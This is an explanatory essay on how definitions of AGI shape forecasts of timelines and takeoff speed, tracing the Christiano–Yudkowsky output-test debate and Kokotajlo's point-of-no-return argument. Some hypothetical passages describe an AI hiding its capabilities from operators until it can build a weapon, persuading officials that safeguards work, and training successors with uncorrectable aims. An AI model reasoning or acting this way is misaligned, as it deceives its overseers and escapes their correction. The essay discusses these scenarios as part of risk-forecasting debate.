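# AGI timelines, takeoff speed and whether AGI is the right target for AI risk work

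## How the definition of AGI moves forecasts of timelines and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks, as opposed to manual work. Researchers who worry that advanced AI could escape human control, or give enormous power to a few people, have long treated AGI as the event to prepare for, and have argued over when it will come and how fast AI will advance afterwards. AI that falls well short of human ability in some respects could reshape the economy, scientific research or the balance of military power before AGI arrives, though both debates tend to assume that AGI comes first. Such early upheaval would call into question whether AGI is still the event to prepare for.

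A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, which need not be AGI. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans at most or all cognitive tasks. *Takeoff* is the period of rapid change between two milestones, traditionally AGI and superintelligence. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of how it performs on tests. AI that falls short of AGI could be transformative, and AGI might not be, at least for a while, if regulators kept it out of hospitals and banks or if it cost too much to run.

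### How high the bar sits

People began using the term AGI in the early 2000s to contrast it with "narrow" AI, programs that each did one thing, such as recognising zip codes or filtering spam. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that the term's vagueness did little harm then because every version of AGI was equally far off.

The definitions differ a good deal. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 charter that AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires a system to exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", in a definition that Toner quotes. The AI researcher François Chollet reserves the term for a system that can efficiently pick up new skills outside its training data. OpenAI has also used a second definition. *Our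 vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out work and autonomy.

It isn't clear which of these definitions is the hardest to meet. The charter's "economically valuable work", read literally, includes plumbing and nursing, so a system could outthink every living scientist and still fall short because it couldn't do physical work. Hassabis's definition doesn't require physical abilities, but a system with any cognitive weak spot would fail it. A model trained on everything written about law and accounting might do most of the paid work in both fields and still fail Chollet's test if it needed thousands of examples to learn a card game that a child learns in ten minutes.

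Whether a definition of AGI requires "most" or "all" cognitive tasks can alone move the forecast date by years. Suppose someone lists every cognitive task with the year in which AI first does it as well as a skilled human. AGI arrives at roughly the median of those years if the definition requires most tasks, and at the latest of them if it requires all, so a single skill that AI fails to master can delay it indefinitely. If AI improved evenly across tasks, the years would be close together and the wording would hardly matter. Toner thinks this once seemed plausible, with AI progressing from mouse to chimp to human, or from preschooler to PhD graduate. Actual systems turned out to be "jagged", very good at some hard things and poor at some easy ones, which spreads the years out.

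Toner counts serious people who announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had already arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. One speaker may mean o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, equipped with tools, while another may mean AI that could run civilisation without any people. Some of the gap between their dates must come from different beliefs about the technology, but we can't tell how much from the dates alone. OpenAI itself now relies less on the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that put less weight on AGI than the charter did and more on the present.

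### Where takeoff starts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined takeoff as the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Katja Grace's reading guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), lays out Bostrom's three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and didn't rule out a slow one. The reasoning rests on a ratio:

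rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because much more money and talent would go into it, and later because the AI would do much of the work itself. He used "crossover" for the point where the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement.

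Crossover and human level are different points, and Grace doubted that Bostrom had shown one would soon follow the other. Grace gave the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend half a percent of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as quickly. This feedback loop would be too small to notice unless Google also sped up most of its employees' other work. Even within Bostrom's scheme, then, the length of a takeoff depends on where it starts, because counting from human level rather than crossover includes the wait between the two.

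*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts from a 2008 online debate that involved the same ambiguity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected a single machine to pass a threshold beyond which it could keep improving itself, and then to quickly pull far ahead of everyone else ("FOOM"). He reasoned that evolution made brains and brains made technology, but neither brains nor technology had redesigned their maker to any great extent, as an AI that could rewrite its own code would. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected faster growth across the whole economy, as after the arrival of farming and of industry, when the pioneers gained only a modest advantage because others copied them and traded with them. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and working hypertext in the 1960s and used its own tools to make better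 tools. The team displaced no one and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about speed, but they were also timing different things. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting some sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week. Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right, allowed some years for reaching the critical point, and held that even a FOOM lasting two years would be enough for his argument. He was measuring from the self-improvement threshold, which could come well before a mind slightly better than human. Hanson was forecasting the next big jump in economic growth. He remarked early on that their estimates didn't yet obviously conflict, since neither of them had claimed that full AGI would be the next big innovation. Scott Alexander, retelling the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), wrote that Yudkowsky's process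 could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from".

Redefining AGI cannot settle the disagreement over whether one project could overtake the rest of the world, because people can take sides on it without agreeing on what AGI is. In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky held a live debate on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion (AI progress that accelerates because AI improves AI) would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had.

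Later writers broadened the meaning of takeoff further. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, defines the starting point as "a certain threshold of capability", often but not always human level. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett compiled the competing meanings and used the term broadly to cover whatever happens to the world as powerful AI develops.

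### One future, several forecasts

With the classic definition, the length of takeoff is a subtraction, and so is a timeline counted from today:

takeoff = date of superintelligence − date of AGI

timeline = date of AGI − today

The timeline runs from today to AGI and takeoff runs from AGI to superintelligence, so together they equal the time from today to superintelligence. That total is the same for everybody who expects the same future, however they define AGI. A lower bar for AGI therefore lengthens takeoff by as many years as it shortens the timeline.

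An invented example shows how large the definition's effect on forecasts can be. The dates are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and aren't a forecast. Suppose that AI can do most desk work under supervision in 2026, automates AI research in 2028, reaches expert level at all cognitive tasks in 2030, and becomes superintelligent in 2031.

| What the forecaster calls AGI | Year it arrives | Timeline from 2026 | Takeoff |
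|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised desk work | 2026 | already here | 5 years |
| Automated AI research | 2028 | 2 years | 3 years |
| Expert level at all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 4 years | 1 year |

Two forecasters who expect the same systems in the same years can seem to disagree about timelines and takeoff because they define AGI differently. One who calls the desk-work system AGI will say that AGI is here and superintelligence is five years away, which sounds relaxed about takeoff. One who reserves the term for expert-level systems will say that AGI is four years away and that the world will then have one year to prepare for superintelligence, which sounds alarmed.

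The start date could be even earlier. Toner thinks that ChatGPT was "general" in a meaningful way when OpenAI released it in November 2022, though it fell below human level in most respects. Counting from that release, the takeoff in the example lasts about nine years, which is close to what Bostrom called slow. The end date can move too. On Bostrom's curve, a system first equals the whole of human civilisation and only later reaches "strong superintelligence". Using the later point as the end would lengthen every takeoff in the table by the time between the two.

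Differing definitions of AGI do little harm as long as readers take the AGI date and the takeoff length from the same forecaster. Combining one forecaster's date with another's takeoff length causes errors. Adding the one-year takeoff, which assumes the expert-level definition, to "AGI in 2026", which assumes the desk-work definition, puts superintelligence in 2027, four years too early. Adding the five-year takeoff to "AGI in 2030" puts it in 2035, four years too late. Anyone who combines a company's optimistic AGI date with a takeoff model that has a much stricter starting point is making this mistake.

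Real forecasts are probability distributions over dates, so subtracting one forecast date from another takes more care. The difference between two mean dates equals the mean gap between the events, as long as the forecaster assigns no probability to either event never happening. This generally isn't true of medians, which forecasters often publish.

The arithmetic also offers a rough way to tell whether forecasters disagree about words or about AI. If they differed only over the meaning of AGI, each year taken off a forecaster's timeline would add a year to their takeoff. Disagreement about the technology will often have the opposite effect, because someone who thinks AI will be slow to speed up its own development has reason to expect both a later AGI and a longer takeoff. Forecasters presumably disagree about both, and the only way to tell the two apart is to ask each forecaster what the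 system will be able to do on the date they give for AGI.

### Capability, impact and the point of no return

Even if everyone agreed on one definition of AGI, a date for it would answer only one of three questions that people use the word to ask: when AI will have a given ability, when AI will change the world, and when it will be too late to reduce the risk.

AI can change the world before AGI arrives. In its charter, OpenAI expects AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI". In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring takeoff by how quickly world output doubles, without reference to any level of machine ability. Alexander explained that the order of events matters for risk work because, if the impact builds up gradually, researchers can study systems slightly below human level and win over governments. If it comes all at once, they need to have safety methods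 ready beforehand, without any trial and error on the actual systems.

AI's effects on the world can also lag far behind its abilities. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky seriously suggested that the world might end before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars, because regulators can delay the cars but not the catastrophe. A commenter on the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* reached a similar view. The commenter expected, with low confidence, that world output wouldn't grow by anything like 25% a year until AI was already very superhuman, assuming that timelines are short, better software alone drives the intelligence explosion and nobody deliberately slows down. In that case, anyone relying on growth figures for a warning would get it too late.

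The third date is the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer change the outcome much. It depends on who controls the systems, how well those people understand them and whether anyone can still switch them off. It could come before or after either of the other two dates. Toner advises naming the specific milestone that is supposed to trigger a great change, such as fully automated AI research, and explaining why it would.

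The invented future shows how timing safety work by a date for "AGI" can go wrong. In one version of it, the company that automates AI research in 2028 keeps the system to itself, and in 2029 the system trains successors with aims that nobody can later correct. The economic statistics for 2029 look ordinary, and expert-level AI is still a year away. A safety team that had timed its work for "AGI in 2030" finishes a year late. Another team, which had called the desk-work system AGI in 2026, may have disbanded by 2027 on the grounds that AGI had arrived and nothing terrible had happened.

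## 2018–2021: Whether takeoff should be measured by economic output

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018) set out the reasoning and the exact test behind the proposal to measure takeoff by world output, which is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. People who work on AI risk argued about the proposal for the next three years. Much of the argument was about whether output would rise early enough to show that AI was becoming dangerous.

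### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argues that AI will start to transform the world before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI. A crude version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI first. That AI would itself transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The same argument applies to the slightly worse AI and its own predecessor, and so on back, which makes the transformation gradual rather than sudden.

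Christiano expected investors to make AI's economic impact grow gradually. He argued that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have made enormous profits by spending half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over.

Christiano thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. One reader doubted that nuclear weapons were an exception. The atomic bombs destroyed two Japanese cities in August 1945, but some historians think that firebombing, the naval blockade and the Soviet invasion of Manchuria did at least as much to end the war. The bomb was a sudden advance in explosive power but perhaps a less sudden one in its effect on the war, so whether it counts as an exception depends partly on what one measures. AI Impacts'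 *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such jumps by how many years of progress at past rates would have produced the same gain. The group found no convincing reason to think a large jump around AGI is more likely than the very low base rate for all technologies suggests, though it called the question open.

Christiano answered several arguments for a sudden jump by arguing that less extreme versions of the same change should come first. If powerful AI would spread through the economy far faster than today's AI does, he expected AI of intermediate power to spread at an intermediate speed. Similarly, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He also doubted that AGI depends on a single missing insight (the "secret sauce"), because he saw few historical examples of this and no reason to think AGI would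 be one. When a reader suggested that a new algorithm might solve some crucial problem in a fundamentally faster way, Christiano replied that he knew of no such jump that had mattered much to the economy. He said one example would change his view a bit, and finding that such jumps were common would change it a lot.

The word "slow" has caused much confusion. In the fast takeoff that Christiano was arguing against, weak AI changes comparatively little until AGI arrives, and growth then jumps from 3% a year to 3000% without stopping at 30%. In a slow takeoff, growth passes through 30% first. If the most powerful AI arrives on the same date in both scenarios, AI has more impact sooner in the slow takeoff. Yudkowsky objected to this wording in a 2021 debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said the date isn't the same in both scenarios, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect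 the large effects to be further in the future. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but it doesn't refute the claim that growth will pass through 30% before it reaches 3000%.

A slow takeoff also doesn't have to take long. Christiano meant a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate, and one reader objected that "slow takeoff" suggested science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* adds that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than a sudden one. That would make sense if useful weak AI helps people build strong AI.

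### The arithmetic of the output test

Christiano turned the idea into a test. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. (Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.) If output doubles in *n* years at a steady rate, then

annual growth = 2^(1/n) − 1

| Output doubles in | Annual growth |
|---|---|
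| about 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output has lately grown by 3 or 4% a year. To double in four years, it would have to grow five or six times as fast.

The four-year doubling also has to end before the one-year doubling starts. Suppose growth runs at 3%, 4%, 6% and 10% in successive years and then jumps to 100%. Output rises by only 25% in the four years before the jump, so this is a fast takeoff. If the periods could overlap, it would count as slow, because output grows by a factor of 2.4 over the four years that end with the jump. Almost any other takeoff would count as slow too. If growth instead runs at 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% before it reaches 100%, output more than doubles before the jump, so takeoff is slow.

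A third possibility, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls "no takeoff", is that output never doubles within a year. Growth could settle at 15% a year, which would be astonishing by historical standards, and the test would never show whether the takeoff had been fast. Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

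### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the best argument for a jump was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, yet chimpanzees do no science and make very little technology. If AI works the same way, tripling the computing power of a chimp-like system and adjusting it slightly could take it from nearly useless to dominant, with no intermediate system that doubles the economy first.

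Alexander roughly estimates the gap between chimp-level and human-level AI by analogy with evolution. The steps from chimp-like ancestors to humans took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of the history of AI research, counted from 1955, is about one year. The comparison is forced, as Alexander acknowledges, but a one-year gap would be too short for a four-year doubling of economic output.

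Christiano replied that evolution selected for whatever helped individual chimpanzees survive and breed, not for skill at technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at science could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they would make such a change as soon as they could. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had overlooked something obvious for years.

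Christiano added that the selection story limits how strongly the leap from chimpanzees to humans counts as evidence against smooth improvement in intelligence. For example, if someone who believes in smooth improvement would have given the selection story a one-in-three chance of being true, then a leap like this had at least a one-in-three chance of happening even in a smooth world. Observing it can therefore at most triple the odds against smoothness, however dramatic it looks.

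Yudkowsky answered that evolution hadn't selected humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet the same brains could master physics, chemistry and metallurgy. He concluded that, in at least some mind designs, a fairly small change brings many abilities at once. He allowed that developers who aim for usefulness might follow a different path, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already had a broad, shallow competence unlike anything in evolution. But he considered "evolution was different, so expect smoothness" an argument from ignorance.

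Alexander ended up thinking that the chimpanzee example deserved little weight, which seems right for the output test. The example shows that a small change in design can have an enormous effect, but the test depends on what companies have to sell, and they might have valuable products before they find such a change.

A reader raised a harder version of the objection, pointing out that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain was roughly the same size as an ordinary person's. Christiano thought the same reply applied, but more weakly, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did to selecting chimpanzees for it. He then tried an analogy with running. If von Neumann stood as far above the average person as someone who runs 50% faster, one could ask how long technology takes to improve by 50%. The land speed record took about eight years, which shrinks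 to less than a year if information technology improves ten times as fast as vehicles. Christiano conceded that this seemed to undermine the point it was meant to support, and he didn't think much of the analogy anyway.

### Other places to put the thresholds

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, commented on the essay in 2018 that neither of the thresholds Bostrom might have meant by "superintelligence" was strategically relevant. Bensinger thought an AI could set off the process without greatly outperforming humans in virtually every field, and that an AI which did outperform them would not necessarily be able to overpower everybody else. The other threshold, "strong superintelligence" that vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellect, seemed arbitrary to Bensinger, who preferred to ask whether an AI can match an average engineer's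 technical abilities in at least one rich, messy area of real science, and whether it is strong enough to prevent anyone from deploying a competing AGI.

Bensinger often summed up MIRI's position as "AGI destroys or saves the world within 5 years of being developed". Five years is long enough to contain a four-year doubling, so this timeline alone doesn't distinguish MIRI's position from Christiano's. Bensinger thought they disagreed more about whether a "proto-AGI", nearly as good as AGI in every strategically important ability, would come first.

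Others still wanted to measure takeoff but proposed different measures. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019) proposes measuring it by how much useful work on AI alignment (getting AI to do what people want) humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. If automation made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, they could do as much work in a one-year takeoff as they now do in a century. Tobias Baumann's definition, included in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, measures how quickly autonomous AI systems increase their share of world economic activity. This is still an economic measure, but a boom with another cause wouldn't count as takeoff.

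### Kokotajlo's case against output

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that people were relying far too much on economic output. He thought the date that matters for risk work is the point of no return, which could come when developers deploy a dangerous AI, when they finish training it, or years earlier, if weaker systems cause events to get out of control. He expected a gradual loss of influence, and thought there was a good chance that it would happen before economic growth sped up.

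By then, the standard definitions included economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Starting from 3%, that means growth of 30% a year and a doubling in about 2.6 years. Because the definition assumes this level of use, Cotra's milestone depends on what the software can do and what it costs, not on how long regulators and companies take to decide about it. Kokotajlo thought this was much better than waiting for the first year in which output doubles, but still wanted caveats added.

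Some of the inferences people drew were weaker. Kokotajlo had heard people argue that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to 8% growth by 2025, because progress is usually continuous. Others said that transformative AI must be at least five years away, or it would already be visible in the growth figures.

Kokotajlo replied that faster growth and the point of no return are both *effects* of what AI can do, and each has its own delay:

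date of faster growth = date of the abilities that raise growth + time for them to spread

point of no return = date of the abilities that cause it + time for them to take effect

The abilities could differ, and the delays could too, so either event could come years before the other. Anyone who expects them to coincide has to explain why. Kokotajlo thought that using economic output to predict AI was like using the trend in global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

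The dates might differ because of cost and speed. AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to speed up the whole economy, but one very clever system might be enough to be the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Companies also need years to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. And an AI with bad aims might not need to conquer anyone. It might only have to help persuade those in power that the existing safeguards work and that the critics are paranoid, which plenty of respected people would already be saying.

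Humans could also pass the point of no return by using AI that has no aims of its own. A company that dismissed the risks might use its latest systems to win the argument about them. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves, so the growth it could have produced never happens. Or AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that governments could no longer deal with the problem.

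Kokotajlo used European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was fairly clear whose culture would spread. Yet on Kokotajlo's graph, world output in 1700 was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution conventionally starts around 1760, and growth took off around 1850. Christiano had once described slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo suggested that in such a takeoff too, the conquests should come before the growth.

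A commenter objected that the graph hid an acceleration in the countries doing the conquering. The commenter used population figures, which are only a rough guide to output but are easier to find:

| Growth per year | Britain | World |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% was fast by the standards of earlier millennia, so someone watching Britain might have noticed something odd well before 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, and thought most of the argument still held with that measure. By the end of the exchange, though, Kokotajlo had decided that the colonial example was weaker evidence than expected for a gap between growth and the point of no return. The argument from separate causes and delays doesn't depend on the example, but without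 it there is less reason to think such a gap is common.

Another commenter asked whether the share prices of AI companies would be a better measure, since investors try to anticipate profits. Kokotajlo thought they were significantly better than world output, though still not great.

Instead of using economic output, Kokotajlo proposed judging how slow a takeoff is by how far five conditions hold in the run-up to the point of no return. Smaller failures ("warning shots") would have given people a chance to learn. The leading AI systems would differ from one another. Many more people would be worried about the risks. Progress would be spread across many projects. The world would already be strange, with new technologies upsetting everyone's plans.

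A takeoff can be slow by these conditions and fast by Christiano's test. Suppose highly profitable AI products have alarmed everybody and there have been plenty of warning shots, but new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. A dangerous AGI needs less time than that to neutralise its opponents, and by the time robots and self-driving cars reach the market, AI has advanced far beyond them. Growth in world output then jumps from 3% to 300% without a period of intermediate growth.

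In Kokotajlo's other scenario, the reverse happens. A government requisitions the country's big computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking. The AGI is clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents quickly, but it's too expensive to transform the economy, and the restrictions it has accepted slow it further. World output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, even though the chance to influence it had passed before most of the growth occurred.

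### How growth could stay normal until the end

Yudkowsky's main forecast in the 2021 debate was that economic growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no earlier year of 30% or 3000% growth. If an AI dismantling the solar system counts as a one-year doubling of output, he was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come before it.

Yudkowsky disputed the second half of Christiano's argument, that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much impact. He argued that a system can contain 95% of its successor's technology and have far less than 95% of its effect. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, added only a small amount of new technology, he said, but still broke the trend in Go performance. He added that no one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and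 carried a tenth of the transactions.

Alexander illustrates the point with an AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes everything in society. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but nobody would experience it as the same.

An AI's circumstances could also create thresholds. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything, because its operators would catch it if it acted sooner. In Alexander's version, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it thinks it will need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to spend a year pretending to be less capable than it is, so economic growth that year is lower than the AI could have made it.

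#### Regulation and slow adoption

Even without any deception, Yudkowsky expected laws and bureaucracy to keep AI out of the growth figures. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that cut the day to an hour would make almost no difference. Governments could raise output enormously by opening their borders and allowing more houses, and they choose not to, so he saw no reason to expect them to let AI build the houses. Flawless machine translation would still leave the other barriers to trade and migration in place. On this view, AI would show up in economic output only once it was clever enough to get around the rules, and an AI that clever would already be dangerous.

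Christiano replied that AI could improve things that are less tightly regulated, such as factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He thought some countries might refuse to build them, but the whole world probably wouldn't. Yudkowsky countered that regulators around the world consistently make the same mistakes, and that the entire developed world rejects open borders. Christiano also thought that output could rise a great deal before most people had adopted anything. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would make up 10 to 20%.

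Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day changed their minds. Research laboratories don't need a regulator's approval to use their own software, so this kind of delay seems less of a danger there than in housing or medicine. But that freedom also makes economic output a less reliable measure of takeoff, because AI could transform research inside a few companies while businesses elsewhere wait for permits.

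#### Self-improvement

One reply to Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement was a comparison with nuclear reactors. In a reactor, each neutron sets off a reaction that releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons per old one. Yudkowsky said that a reactor behaves very differently at a factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations about 45 are left at the lower factor and there are about 22 billion at the higher one, so a continuous change in the design can produce a drastic change in the result.

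Christiano answered by comparing how fast human researchers improve AI with how fast AI improves itself. AI's contribution starts out smaller but grows faster, so it eventually overtakes the human contribution. At that point, progress should be about as fast as humans alone were making it, with AI doubling in capability over something like a year. Christiano asked why AI would overtake humans only once it could double in ten seconds, since a slower version would have overtaken them earlier.

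This makes a sudden leap at the crossover less likely, but progress afterwards could still be very quick. Christiano imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after six months, and again after three more. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). A four-year doubling of world output doesn't fit into that year, so for takeoff to be slow by Christiano's test, most of the doubling has to happen beforehand, driven by AI that hasn't yet transformed AI research.

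Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could quantify the speed of AI research. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls, or how much results improve for a fixed investment. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

#### Trillions of dollars or an odd prototype

Christiano attributed AlphaGo's leap to a lack of earlier investment in Go programs, which individual programmers had written until a large laboratory took an interest. Christiano argued that AGI would be different because companies would by then have invested trillions in AI and made all the easy improvements. At the time, Christiano put research spending at about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion a year for computer hardware. Christiano said Yudkowsky's view would look more plausible if somebody spent $1 trillion in a single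 year when all previous spending on AI research came to only $100 billion.

Yudkowsky replied that AGI might not come from the work that attracts the most money. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a sideline compared with the world's other spending on transport, and the first atomic bomb was an odd prototype within military research. Dangerous AI could similarly emerge at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry. Christiano's view required the path to AGI to be widely known and already followed by everyone with money, whereas Yudkowsky thought investors often miss the most important path. Yudkowsky admitted that AGI might come from the heavily funded work, and expected everyone to die in that case too.

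#### The bet they couldn't settle

Each accused the other's side of explaining events only afterwards, so they looked for a bet. Christiano proposed that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom", which he thought very likely. Output doubles in a little over seven years at that rate, so this was a much lower bar than the four-year test. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He agreed that 10% growth clearly driven by AI would make Christiano's story look much more likely, though it wouldn't contradict his own model. Another difficulty was that Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended.

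They did no better with OpenAI's new programming assistant, Codex. Christiano expected its value to start out modest and grow smoothly. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two years.

Christiano's main lesson from the evening was that Yudkowsky expected someone to come out of nowhere with an AI that could end the world, but not with one that earned a fortune. That removed most of the disagreements they could have tested early. Christiano was willing to accept this, but thought that Yudkowsky then should not claim that past events had supported the fast-takeoff view.

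### What each yardstick would detect

Christiano's test will register a slow takeoff if companies sell enough useful AI to keep world economic growth at 20% a year for four years, but it might also register one for other reasons. Yudkowsky imagined a language model that persuades voters on Twitter to accept open borders and new housing. World output doubles in four years, but the AGI that follows is no less deadly. The test also can't detect an AI that hides its abilities, a superpower that hoards its best systems, or a $10,000-an-hour AGI that has won without anyone noticing. A four-year doubling would be hard to miss, but normal growth means either that AI is still weak or that it is strong and hasn't yet affected the economy. In Yudkowsky's scenario, no one would be alive to record the one-year doubling needed to confirm that a takeoff was fast.

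The date of the point of no return is more important but much harder to observe. Historians can argue that Europe's dominance was settled by 1700, but people living in the preceding century probably couldn't have named the year. Warning shots, public alarm and the number of leading projects are visible as they happen, and tracking them would reveal some dangers that don't show up in growth figures. Kokotajlo deliberately gave no cut-off for them because he thought measuring the right thing mattered more than precision, so two people could watch the same events and disagree about how slow the takeoff was.

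Yudkowsky's threshold, the point when AI's improvements to itself begin to multiply, would matter more than any growth rate if it exists. When asked for an observable sign of it before the end, Yudkowsky suggested only that there might be one about six months ahead, and that the decisive system might first stand out on tasks few people were then watching. Bensinger's question about matching an average engineer is easier to check early, because researchers can test it in a laboratory before any customer has used the AI. But even if the AI matched the engineer, they wouldn't know how much time they had left.

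## 2020–2023: What early impact would mean for safety work

In April 2022, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research argued that if AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, many more people will be working on its risks by then, and they may repeat or replace much of what safety researchers do today. He thought the answers to very basic questions about what safety researchers should be doing now depend on how important AI is just before AGI, and said he had only just noticed how much this matters.

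### Who will do the work

In a fast takeoff, weak AI changes comparatively little, so the risk of AI taking over never looks much more obvious than it does today. Few newcomers have a reason to work on alignment, so people worried about extinction do most of the research. Their position is much like that of scientists in any other field who have a technical problem they want to solve.

In a slow takeoff, companies run into alignment problems in their products long before any product could take over the world. Companies have commercial reasons to fix these problems, so Shlegeris expected industry to do a lot of work on many parts of alignment. People worried about extinction should then try to predict which parts industry will neglect. Shlegeris described this as a "weird collaboration across time" with a larger group of future researchers, who will be in charge of powerful systems but may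 not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. Choosing a research project then depends partly on guessing which things will become obvious to different people, and when.

Shlegeris's example was a set of methods for training AI on tasks that people find hard to check. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. In *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, a new model learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. Shlegeris came to think that companies would adopt simple versions of these methods without encouragement. Developers who use a model to answer their own questions will also ask it to help check its successor, and having two models argue with each other is an obvious thing to try. In that case, Christiano and others who worked on these methods were mostly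 predicting what developers would do anyway and how far the methods could go. Shlegeris summed this up as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal", which he called slightly exaggerated. He was less sure that companies would push the methods to their limits.

OpenAI was soon planning something similar. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) wrote that the company would use AI to help humans evaluate the outputs of more complex models, and later to come up with new alignment techniques. This is only weak evidence that companies adopt such methods unprompted, because OpenAI already employed alignment researchers and Christiano was one of the draft's reviewers.

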